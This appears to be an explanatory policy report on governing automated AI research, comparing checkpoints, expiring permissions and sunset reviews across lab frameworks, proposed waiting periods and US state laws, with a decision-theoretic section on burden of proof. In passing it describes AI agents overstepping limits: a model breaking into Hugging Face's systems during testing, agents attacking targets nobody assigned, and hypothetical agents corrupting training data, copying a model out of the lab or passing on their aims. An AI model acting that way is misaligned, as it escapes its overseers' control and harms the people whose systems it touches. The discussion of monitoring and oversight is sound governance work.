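# Decision checkpoints, default-off authorizations and sunset reviews for automated AI research

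## What the three devices are and why they are proposed

Decision checkpoints, default-off authorizations and sunset reviews are three procedures for controlling how much AI research a company hands over to AI systems. A decision checkpoint is a point at which a named person or body must give approval before the company lets its AI agents do more. A default-off authorization is a permission that does not exist until someone grants it and that ends on a set date unless someone renews it. A sunset review is a scheduled reassessment of a rule or permission that expires on a set date unless someone acts to keep it. All three are meant to make someone decide, openly and on the record, what would otherwise happen without a decision. It is still an open question whether they do this or only lead to routine sign-offs.

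An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, writing and running code, without a person directing each step. AI R&D automation is the use of such systems to do the research and engineering by which companies make new AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Automation can apply to any of these stages. It can be as limited as a model suggesting hypotheses to a human researcher, or as extensive as teams of AI agents doing all the research.

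Most automated AI research happens out of public view, through internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model it built, whether or not the public can use it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that labs used Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them. Rules that apply only at public release therefore do not address the risks of automated research, because a model can help build its successor without ever being released. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement for the endpoint, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company writes that it has not reached this point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

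### How autonomy grows by small permissions

A lab can automate much of its AI research through a series of small steps. At first, an agent is allowed only to suggest code, which an engineer reads before using. Then it may merge its changes directly into the shared codebase. Next it may launch experiments that a researcher has specified, and later it may choose which experiments to run. Eventually it may train a successor model from a short instruction. Each step increases the agent's autonomy, which is how much it may do, and with what resources, before a person must approve.

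Each step toward more automation looks like a convenience to the people about to take it. An engineer who has accepted the last two hundred suggestions unchanged can reasonably argue against reading the next two hundred. A researcher who must click "approve" before every overnight run will sooner or later ask for a standing permission. A manager can grant each of these reasonable requests without considering whether agents should be running the lab's experiments. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described this progression in numbered steps. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as placing Anthropic on step 3 and "pushing toward 4", where Claude starts most of the agents and people "monitor by exception".

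The most detailed public figures on the automation of AI research come from Anthropic. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) sets out three measurements: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its computing power goes. The first uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that make up the work of a frontier lab and rates each from 0 (AI not used) to 5 (AI autonomous). At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output.

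Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's R&D work, and more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher. Six months earlier, Claude had led less than 1%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

To get the 26% figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then looked into how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The figure therefore depends on a Claude model's grading of Claude's share of the work, on a scale that Epoch AI itself calls "quite subjective". The jump from under 1% is probably also due in part to where the line between levels 3 and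 4 falls. If most of the work is already at level 3, a moderate improvement can move many tasks to level 4 at once. The next jump could be as quick for the same reason.

Figures from other companies are cruder. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues reported that AI wrote half of Google's new code, and by October Bodkin and colleagues were citing 75% or more for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Code is easy to count but a poor proxy for research. Anthropic's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* calls the real gain in productivity unclear.

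The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can be fairly sure that progress has sped up, but much less sure by how much.

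About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a Chinese financial news report. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. An automatic monitor that checks actions before agents carry them out had stopped roughly one in 47,000. A second monitor, which checks finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer, IT之家 reports. If people had to approve every decision, at one minute each, a billion decisions a month would keep about 100,000 people busy full time, so human sign-off on individual actions is not feasible at this scale. People can still decide which permissions the agents hold, and all three devices work at that level.

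Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which reports similar figures, has proposed a threshold at which the numbers would trigger a limit. The share of work that Claude leads could therefore go from 26% to 60% without anyone having to decide whether to allow it.

### The three devices in one lab

A hypothetical lab lets its agents launch training experiments on their own within a compute budget of 10,000 GPU-hours a week. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one of the processors that labs train models on, so the budget is enough to run about 60 of them continuously. The agents have done well, and the research team wants to raise the budget to 100,000 GPU-hours a week.

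Without any of the devices, a team lead raises the budget by changing a number in a settings file. More likely, the lead raises it in steps, to 20,000, 40,000, 80,000 and then 100,000. No single step more than doubles the budget, and nobody ever considers the tenfold rise as a whole. Each device interrupts this process in a different way.

| Device | What triggers a decision | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
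|---|---|---|---|
| Decision checkpoint | A request to expand what agents may do | A named person or body | Agents keep the autonomy they already have, with no end date |
| Default-off authorization | A request for the permission, and later its end date | Whoever has the power to grant it | The permission never begins or, if it has begun, ends on the date |
| Sunset review | A date on the calendar | The body responsible for the reassessment, such as a board, an agency or a legislature | The permission or rule ends, even if it is a rule that restrains agents |

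The devices differ most in the last column. Under a checkpoint, inaction preserves whatever budget is in force. If the approver never acts on the request, the agents stay at 10,000 GPU-hours. Once the approver signs, the budget becomes 100,000 and stays there without further action. The approver decides only once, so if the lab later puts a stronger model into the same agents, that model gets a budget somebody approved for a weaker one, unless the rule treats a new model as an expansion in its own right.

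With a default-off authorization, the approver grants the 100,000 until, for example, 31 March. On 1 April the agents drop back to 10,000 unless someone has renewed the permission. Inaction now reduces autonomy, and the people who want the larger budget have to ask for it again. However, a forgotten form can halt good experiments halfway. A lab that has had this happen once will be tempted to make renewal automatic, which would leave the end date with no effect.

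A sunset review requires someone to look back over the authorization period and examine what the agents did with the budget, what the monitors caught, and whether the lab would grant the same permission today. Without this review, an approver could renew the authorization with a one-line email. The end date sets the deadline for the decision, and the review provides grounds for renewing or refusing.

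A sunset can also apply to a rule, and then inaction may remove a limit instead of a permission. If the 10,000-hour ceiling is part of a company policy that expires at the end of the year, and nobody renews the policy, the agents will have no limit. To tell whether an AI rule with a sunset clause is cautious, one therefore has to know what expires.

The trigger also needs to be defined carefully. A checkpoint for "any raise that more than doubles the budget" would never have fired in the lab above, where the budget grew through four modest raises. It would have to measure growth from the last level that someone approved. One practical advantage of using compute as the trigger is that an outsider could in principle check whether the agents kept to their budget. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description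 of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

But compute measures only the size of an experiment, and a small experiment that finds a better training method may matter far more than a large routine one. Field, Douglas and Krueger encountered this difficulty when they surveyed 25 AI researchers in 2026. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet the researchers doubted that anyone could draw an effective line around it. Bodkin and colleagues quote one of them as saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. There may be no clean solution, but a lab can use several triggers at once (a larger budget, a new model, a new kind of task) and accept some needless reviews. Other proposals are based on time instead, such as a waiting period after training during which a lab may not use a new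 model to improve future ones.

### The 2024 red line

Prominent computer scientists backed the idea that a person must approve before AI improves AI, and did so before the current figures existed. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on a list of red lines. The first, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), rules out any AI that can replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories counted the creation of new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities" as self-improvement, so the line covers a lab that uses one model to build the next. They said developers must show that their systems will not cross it. A later statement, IDAIS's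 *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, specified that developers must show this to their domestic authorities.

The red line's wording sets two conditions, approval and assistance, and the assistance condition is weakening. At level 3 of the Epoch AI scale, a person still makes the decisions and combines the pieces of work, which is assistance by any reading. At level 4, the person supervises, corrects and approves. As work moves from level 3 to level 4, the red line depends more and more on approval.

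The signatories did not define approval. Bodkin and colleagues object strongly to this. They argue that approving AI-written output without comprehending it is "meaningless", and they know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on evidence that the responsible people understand what they are building. More recent statements of intent have the same gap. For example, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December 2026, "We must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), which leaves open what the overseeing human has to do.

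Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which a person understands the process and exercises informed control over it. They also warn that a company capable of oversight may skip it to save money or time. How much understanding is enough is open to dispute. Programmers rarely read the machine code that their compilers produce, and their software still mostly does what they intended. Chan and colleagues use a similar comparison to suggest that AI tools might help people oversee more complex work than they could follow line by line. A less demanding condition, which can be tested, is that the approver's answer should depend on the evidence.

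### What counts as rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping is approval that would have been given whatever the evidence showed. An approval rate cannot establish whether this is happening, because it does not measure what the approver would have done with different evidence.

Suppose the lab's teams file 20 requests for more agent autonomy in a year, and 19 of them rest on good evidence. A careful approver would pass 19 (95%) and one who signs everything would pass all 20, so a year's totals are too similar to tell the two apart. Their approval rates for weak requests would distinguish them, at zero and 100%, but here those rates rest on a single request.

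A high approval rate may mean that the checkpoint is working, because teams revise or drop weak requests before filing them. For example, a team that wants 100,000 GPU-hours might talk to the approver first, learn that the monitoring could not keep up with that many experiments, and file for 30,000 instead. Another team might drop its request after a bad test result. The official record would then contain one request and one approval, although the approver's judgement had changed the outcome twice. Nor does a low approval rate prove that the approver is weighing safety. An approver who rejects a third of requests because processors are short might still approve anything that fits the hardware budget, whatever the safety tests found.

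A proper test compares what happens to strong and weak requests, including those that teams withdrew or cut down before filing, so the lab has to keep its drafts. If there are too few past requests to compare, the lab can plant one. It can give the approver a request for the tenfold budget, attach a safety evaluation that clearly failed, and see whether the approver signs it. Similarly, Chan and colleagues propose directing an AI system to sabotage experiments and checking whether the agent oversight systems that Bodkin and colleagues describe catch it. Approvers who expect planted requests may read more carefully than they otherwise would, which weakens the test but is hardly a reason for a lab that wants careful approvers to avoid it.

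## What AI companies, lawmakers and researchers have proposed or adopted

By December 2026, AI companies, three American states and several research groups had published rules or proposals that bear on automated AI research. This section compares them by what triggers a decision, what happens if nobody makes one, who makes the final decision, and whether permissions expire. Almost none of them make permissions expire. Several of the proposals do include a prohibition that expires.

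### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide which safeguards a model needs. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of dangerous capability, including AI self-improvement, the ability of a system to accelerate AI research. OpenAI set two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical.

OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI must then keep the model under strict security controls. For a model with High hacking ability, the company also requires safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment. The self-improvement entry does not include this requirement, although a separate table lists a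 report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for any model rated High.

That gap now applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated High for self-improvement at its launch in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra was still subject to tougher safeguards because it also rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model with the same research skills but weaker hacking skills would have been subject to less strict ones.

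OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement as fully automated AI R&D and gives two signs of it. The early sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

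This rule is default-off only after someone determines that a model has crossed the threshold. Work then stops until someone acts to restart it. If nobody makes that determination, development continues. The halt can also end fairly easily, because the entry calls for a specification of safeguards, which OpenAI writes itself, although other parts of the framework require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. After work resumes, the company has no set date for justifying it again.

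Staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, uses it to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group then assesses a second report on the planned safeguards and recommends going ahead, testing further or adding protections. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without them, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors may reverse a decision.

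Under OpenAI's procedure, a named person makes the decision, which many procedures don't require, but that person also runs the business that wants the model. If the board doesn't intervene, little in the procedure requires the decision to depend on the evidence. The one-year terms of Safety Advisory Group members are about the only thing in the framework that expires. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but the old text stays in force if the review is late or changes nothing.

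OpenAI's framework covers new agentic systems that substantially advance the capability frontier, including significant agents that only the company's own staff use. It also covers changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if they make the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". The hypothetical lab raised its agents' weekly budget from 10,000 GPU-hours to 100,000. A single tenfold raise might count as such a deployment change, but four modest raises probably would not. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

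A further clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI itself judges whether most of them are met.

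In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to an unreleased model breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing and to Astra approaching the Critical cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI still used the old thresholds on 1 September, when it declared Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, and it used the same categories and levels in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

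### Late, self-certified and hard to measure

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* had already criticized the Critical threshold for self-improvement in May 2026, on three grounds. The first is that the halt would come too late, because a fivefold speed-up that must last several months would let about three years of progress accumulate beforehand. That figure is right if "several" means seven, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 35 months' worth of progress. The second is that OpenAI certifies itself. In the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside evaluator had examined. The third is that nobody can measure the threshold, because OpenAI has not defined what counts as a "generational improvement", how to compare one release with another, or how many months the speed-up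 must last.

The early sign could in principle answer the complaint about lateness, since a superhuman research agent might appear well before three years of progress had accumulated. But OpenAI's framework contains no test for such an agent either, so the complaint about measurement applies to both signs. The proposed remedy is to halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon on METR's tests has passed two months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The rule's main advantage is that an outsider could tell on a given day whether a model had crossed the line. But the time horizon is still a proxy, and tasks that take a skilled person two months are expensive to build and slow to calibrate.

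Other companies set different thresholds. According to the same critique, Anthropic used a twofold speed-up where OpenAI used a fivefold one. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined the twofold speed-up as one year with as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI. At its AI research thresholds, DeepMind also extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Such a review is closer to a decision checkpoint than a rule about public release is, because it comes before the company's own researchers use the model at scale.

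All these thresholds measure the model, but a lab can give the same model larger budgets, longer unsupervised runs and the right to choose its own experiments. The small permissions described earlier add up in this way.

### Bans that expire

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that period were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones, so the extra time would have been of little use. He thought the case for slowing down had since grown stronger because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had given them.

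In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, quotes several of them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The first, as he quotes it, would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally. This timing is well chosen because the model would not yet have done any work on its successor. Government agencies or licensed third parties would also test frontier models, and evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would check the company's safety practices.

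Government could then block a public release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A company that has completed its assessment may go ahead unless an official intervenes, so an agency too overworked to intervene would allow everything by default. Another of the principles would reverse that default. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei as favouring a block on models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The company would have to make those improvements to move past each threshold, though Amodei's phrase does not specify the thresholds.

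The most concrete of the five principles is a waiting period after a new model finishes training, before it may help improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially.

A waiting period works in the opposite way to a default-off authorization, because permission begins automatically when the ban expires and has no end date. Even if the safety tests are late or nobody has read them, the company may then use the model for AI research for as long as it likes, unless someone at the agency acts to prevent it. Lawmakers could add a checkpoint by requiring a named official to accept the test results before the waiting period ends, though models would sit idle whenever the official was slow.

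In Amodei's wording, the wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab that improves its model in twenty small steps might never produce one that is significantly better than the last. Lifland's group welcomes the proposed wait, and its estimates of the delay assume that every incremental improvement would trigger one, which it acknowledges is generous. Regulators would also have to say what the new model may do during the wait. Amodei's wording bars only work that would "enhance the capabilities" of future frontier models, so safety research might be allowed, but labs will disagree about which research counts as safety research.

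Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses any new advanced model to help build successors, and may lengthen the wait over time. Reuters attributes the difference between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the announcement, in an offering that raised $81 billion. A short wait is also about what one would expect from a company acting alone, since its rivals don't have to wait. Anthropic sets the length and decides which models count. Its embedded evaluators could check whether it keeps to the 14 days, but their role is only to verify and report.

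In the same announcement, Anthropic made a stricter commitment to postpone pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and to extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by then. This is default-off in form, because the run does not begin until the company decides that the conditions are right. The company is again the only judge, and it has described the conditions too loosely for an outsider to tell in January whether it has met them.

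The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026, includes the longest wait. Under one of its four options, only models that finished training at least about nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. That is roughly three to four and a half times Amodei's period and about 20 times Anthropic's. Because most companies wouldn't want to hold back a finished product for nine months, the public would probably get each model before the lab's own researchers could use it for AI research. This would give outsiders time to discover a model's faults before it shaped the next one. The rule would also restrict companies more as AI progress sped up, so people who doubt that progress will accelerate have less reason to oppose it.

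To enforce any of these bans, auditors need to decide whether what a model is doing amounts to AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some practice. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies learned to disguise banned research as exempt work.

### Thresholds with the numbers left out

In a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,000 AI company employees asked for the means to control the pace of automated research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded by proposing that analysts specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

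Research continues by default under this plan, and more or less freely until a threshold is reached. Even then, the plan relies on an incentive. IFP does not set the thresholds, and asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to develop guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth. Planning the response before setting the thresholds is defensible, because people who disagree about how fast AI will improve may still agree on what to do if it improves very fast. But someone has to set the thresholds before that happens, and IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have if progress stays exponential.

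OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. AI labs would have to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

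OpenAI favours measuring perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute on a fixed set of documents. Its weakness as a trigger for oversight of AI research is that a lab can make a model far more useful as a researcher, through later training and better tools, without much changing the underlying model's perplexity. Altman and Brockman also say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the actual concern but harder to express as a number.

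### State laws and the White House Accord

American law on frontier AI works mainly through disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. The framework must cover how the developer reviews those risks when it decides to use a model extensively in-house. Developers must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, but none of this requires the state's approval.

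SB 53 gives company promises some legal weight, because California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices line up with the California law and the European Union's code of practice, and described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. A developer can still lawfully change its framework, including any threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

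New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei credits it with encouraging other companies to host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has done.

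None of these four texts contains an authorization that expires. Companies do not need permission from California, New York, Illinois or the White House to hand their research to AI agents, so there is nothing to renew. The Illinois audit comes closest to a sunset review because it happens on a schedule rather than in response to a problem, but its findings do not stop a lab's agents from working unless someone takes further action.

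Anthropic (2026) wants Congress to go further. In June it published a proposed framework that would make developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and engage external evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, and that government could block risky models. Evaluators would also be rated and assigned, so that companies could not choose a lenient one. The six-monthly report is another scheduled review with no expiry attached. It would become a sunset review if Congress made a lab's permission for automated research depend on an accepted report, but Anthropic has not asked for that.

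The main rules and proposals compare as follows.

| Rule | Trigger | If nobody acts | Who decides | What expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | OpenAI determines that a model can fully automate AI research | Development stays halted, once OpenAI has made the determination | CEO or designee; the board can reverse | Nothing |
| Proposed 60 to 90-day wait | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | The model may join AI research when the wait ends | An agency, if it chooses to lengthen the wait | The ban |
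| Anthropic's 14-day trial | A new advanced model | The model may join AI research after 14 days | Anthropic | The ban |
| Nine-month rule | A model finishes training | The model may join AI research after about nine months | Government sets the rule; auditors check compliance | The ban |
| IFP's conditional thresholds | Automated research exceeds a threshold, still to be set | Research continues | Government, in a manner still to be settled | Nothing |
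| OpenAI's shared limits | A model is about to pass a capability threshold | Labs stay below the threshold | Unspecified | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Publication duties and a reporting schedule | Research continues | The company | Nothing |

### Who wants more, and who wants less

Some critics think AI R&D should stop, and that these measures would only regulate its speed. Lifland and his colleagues would pause it as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic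 would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei and Lifland differ over how much time safety needs. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, longer than America's lead over China, and so considers domestic rules alone inadequate. A well-run system of checkpoints and waits could be most of what is needed if Amodei is right, but would mainly be useful as practice and as a first step towards a treaty if Lifland is. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is also unpersuaded that careful operation will be enough, and calls the standard Anthropic presents as a model for the industry "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further on frontier safety.

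Another dispute, largely among people who agree that AI research should slow down, is over whether to use numbers or judgement. The AI Futures Project's numerical options include requiring companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers and 25% to published safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. An auditor can check these shares without judging whether a model is dangerous. The same shares also apply to every company, so an official with a grudge would find it hard to use them to punish one lab.

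The drawback is that fixed shares do not adjust to events. If a lab catches its model trying to pass its own aims on to the next one, the lab should withdraw the model, but a cap on research computing does not require that. Fixed limits also gain most of their time while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is least useful. In August the AI Futures Project therefore described an ideal system based on judgement, in which independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations and government would keep it below a maximum, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. It warned that companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. By December, Lifland was arguing for caps on research computing and against relying on safety cases for now. These positions are compatible, because the August proposal described an ideal and Lifland was addressing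 what government could run today. For a sign-off procedure, the warning about pressure matters most, because companies will try to persuade any approver who must exercise judgement.

Others suspect the motives of companies that ask for rules. In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests, including tests for automated R&D. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for its share offering days before it urged the industry to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that his advocacy has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve itself.

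The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Licensed testers, resident evaluators and six-monthly reports cost a large company little relative to its revenue but could seriously burden a small one, unless the law exempts it. A waiting period is a poor way to protect a leading company, because it applies to whoever has just trained a significantly better model, and a competitor some months behind might not have to wait at all.

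IFP warns against slowing AI lightly, because more capable systems could bring new medicines and faster economic growth. It wants early measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than feared, and that do not put careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI, which paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", argues that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind. The risk of falling behind also gives a company that acts alone a reason to keep its checkpoints easy to pass.

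## Who has to prove what when the default is no

An approver who receives a request for more agent autonomy has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what to do if the evidence leaves the risk unclear. Once someone has put values on success and failure, the approver can calculate the acceptable risk with simple arithmetic. What to do when the risk is unclear depends on who carries the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce enough evidence or lose the decision.

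### The approval rule

Suppose an expansion of autonomy gains G when it goes well and loses L when it fails, both compared with leaving things as they are. If it fails with probability p, approving yields (1 − p)G − pL on average, and refusing yields zero. Approving is the better choice only when

p < G / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 99, the limit is 1%. The limit depends only on the ratio of L to G. If a failure would be 9 times as bad as a success would be good, the approver can accept a risk of up to 10%, and if it would be 9,999 times as bad, only 0.01%.

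In the hypothetical lab that wants to raise its agents' weekly budget from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, G might be a few months of faster research. L might be the harm from agents corrupting the next model's training data or copying that model outside the lab. The lab can estimate G roughly, but nobody can estimate L well, and a tenfold disagreement about L changes the limit by about the same factor.

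L also depends on whose losses the approver counts. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) models two developers who each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage r to each of them. At r = 3/4, a developer who starts alone gains 1/4 while the other loses 3/4, a combined loss of 1/2. A company approver who counts only the company's losses would say yes, while a public official who counts everyone's would say no. At r = 1/4 both would say yes, and at r = 3/2 both would say no because starting hurts even the developer who does it.

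The answer can also change if a rival has already started. Conitzer also considers a case in which self-improvement is either ruinous or harmless no matter who starts it, so a second start adds no risk. A developer who holds back after a rival has started faces the same danger and forgoes the benefit. The added L is zero, so the approval rule permits anything. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who light candles in a house that may be extremely flammable, each because the other does. Conitzer suggests that people would most likely get into such a situation gradually, having always lit small candles until only large ones were on sale. Labs used to granting small permissions could get there the same way.

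### What clean trials can show

Say the lab runs 100 trials of its agents under the larger budget and none of them fails. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

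| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on p | Largest ratio of L to G at which the bound is within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 32 |
| 300 | 1% | about 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 999 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 9,999 |

If the limit is 1%, the lab's 100 clean trials don't settle whether p is below it, so the outcome depends on the default. Under a default of no, the lab has to show that p is below 1%. It can show only that p is probably below 3%, so the approver refuses. Under a default of yes, an objector has to show that p is above 1%. The clean trials are no evidence of that, so the budget goes up. To satisfy the approver under a default of no, the lab would need about 300 clean trials, or about 30,000 if the limit were 0.01%.

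Either default produces mistakes. A system that fails in 0.1% of trials is ten times safer than the 1% limit requires, but it has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. After one failure, the lab needs roughly 475 trials in total to show that the failure rate is below 1%. A system that fails in 2% of trials, twice the limit, has a 13% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure.

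Strictly, the approval rule calls for the approver's best estimate of p, not an upper bound. If the approver initially treats every value of p as equally likely, that estimate is 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials. After 100 clean trials it is 0.98%, just under the limit, so this approver would say yes. Requiring the 95% bound adds a safety margin, which is desirable mainly because the lab designs the trials and has an interest in the result.

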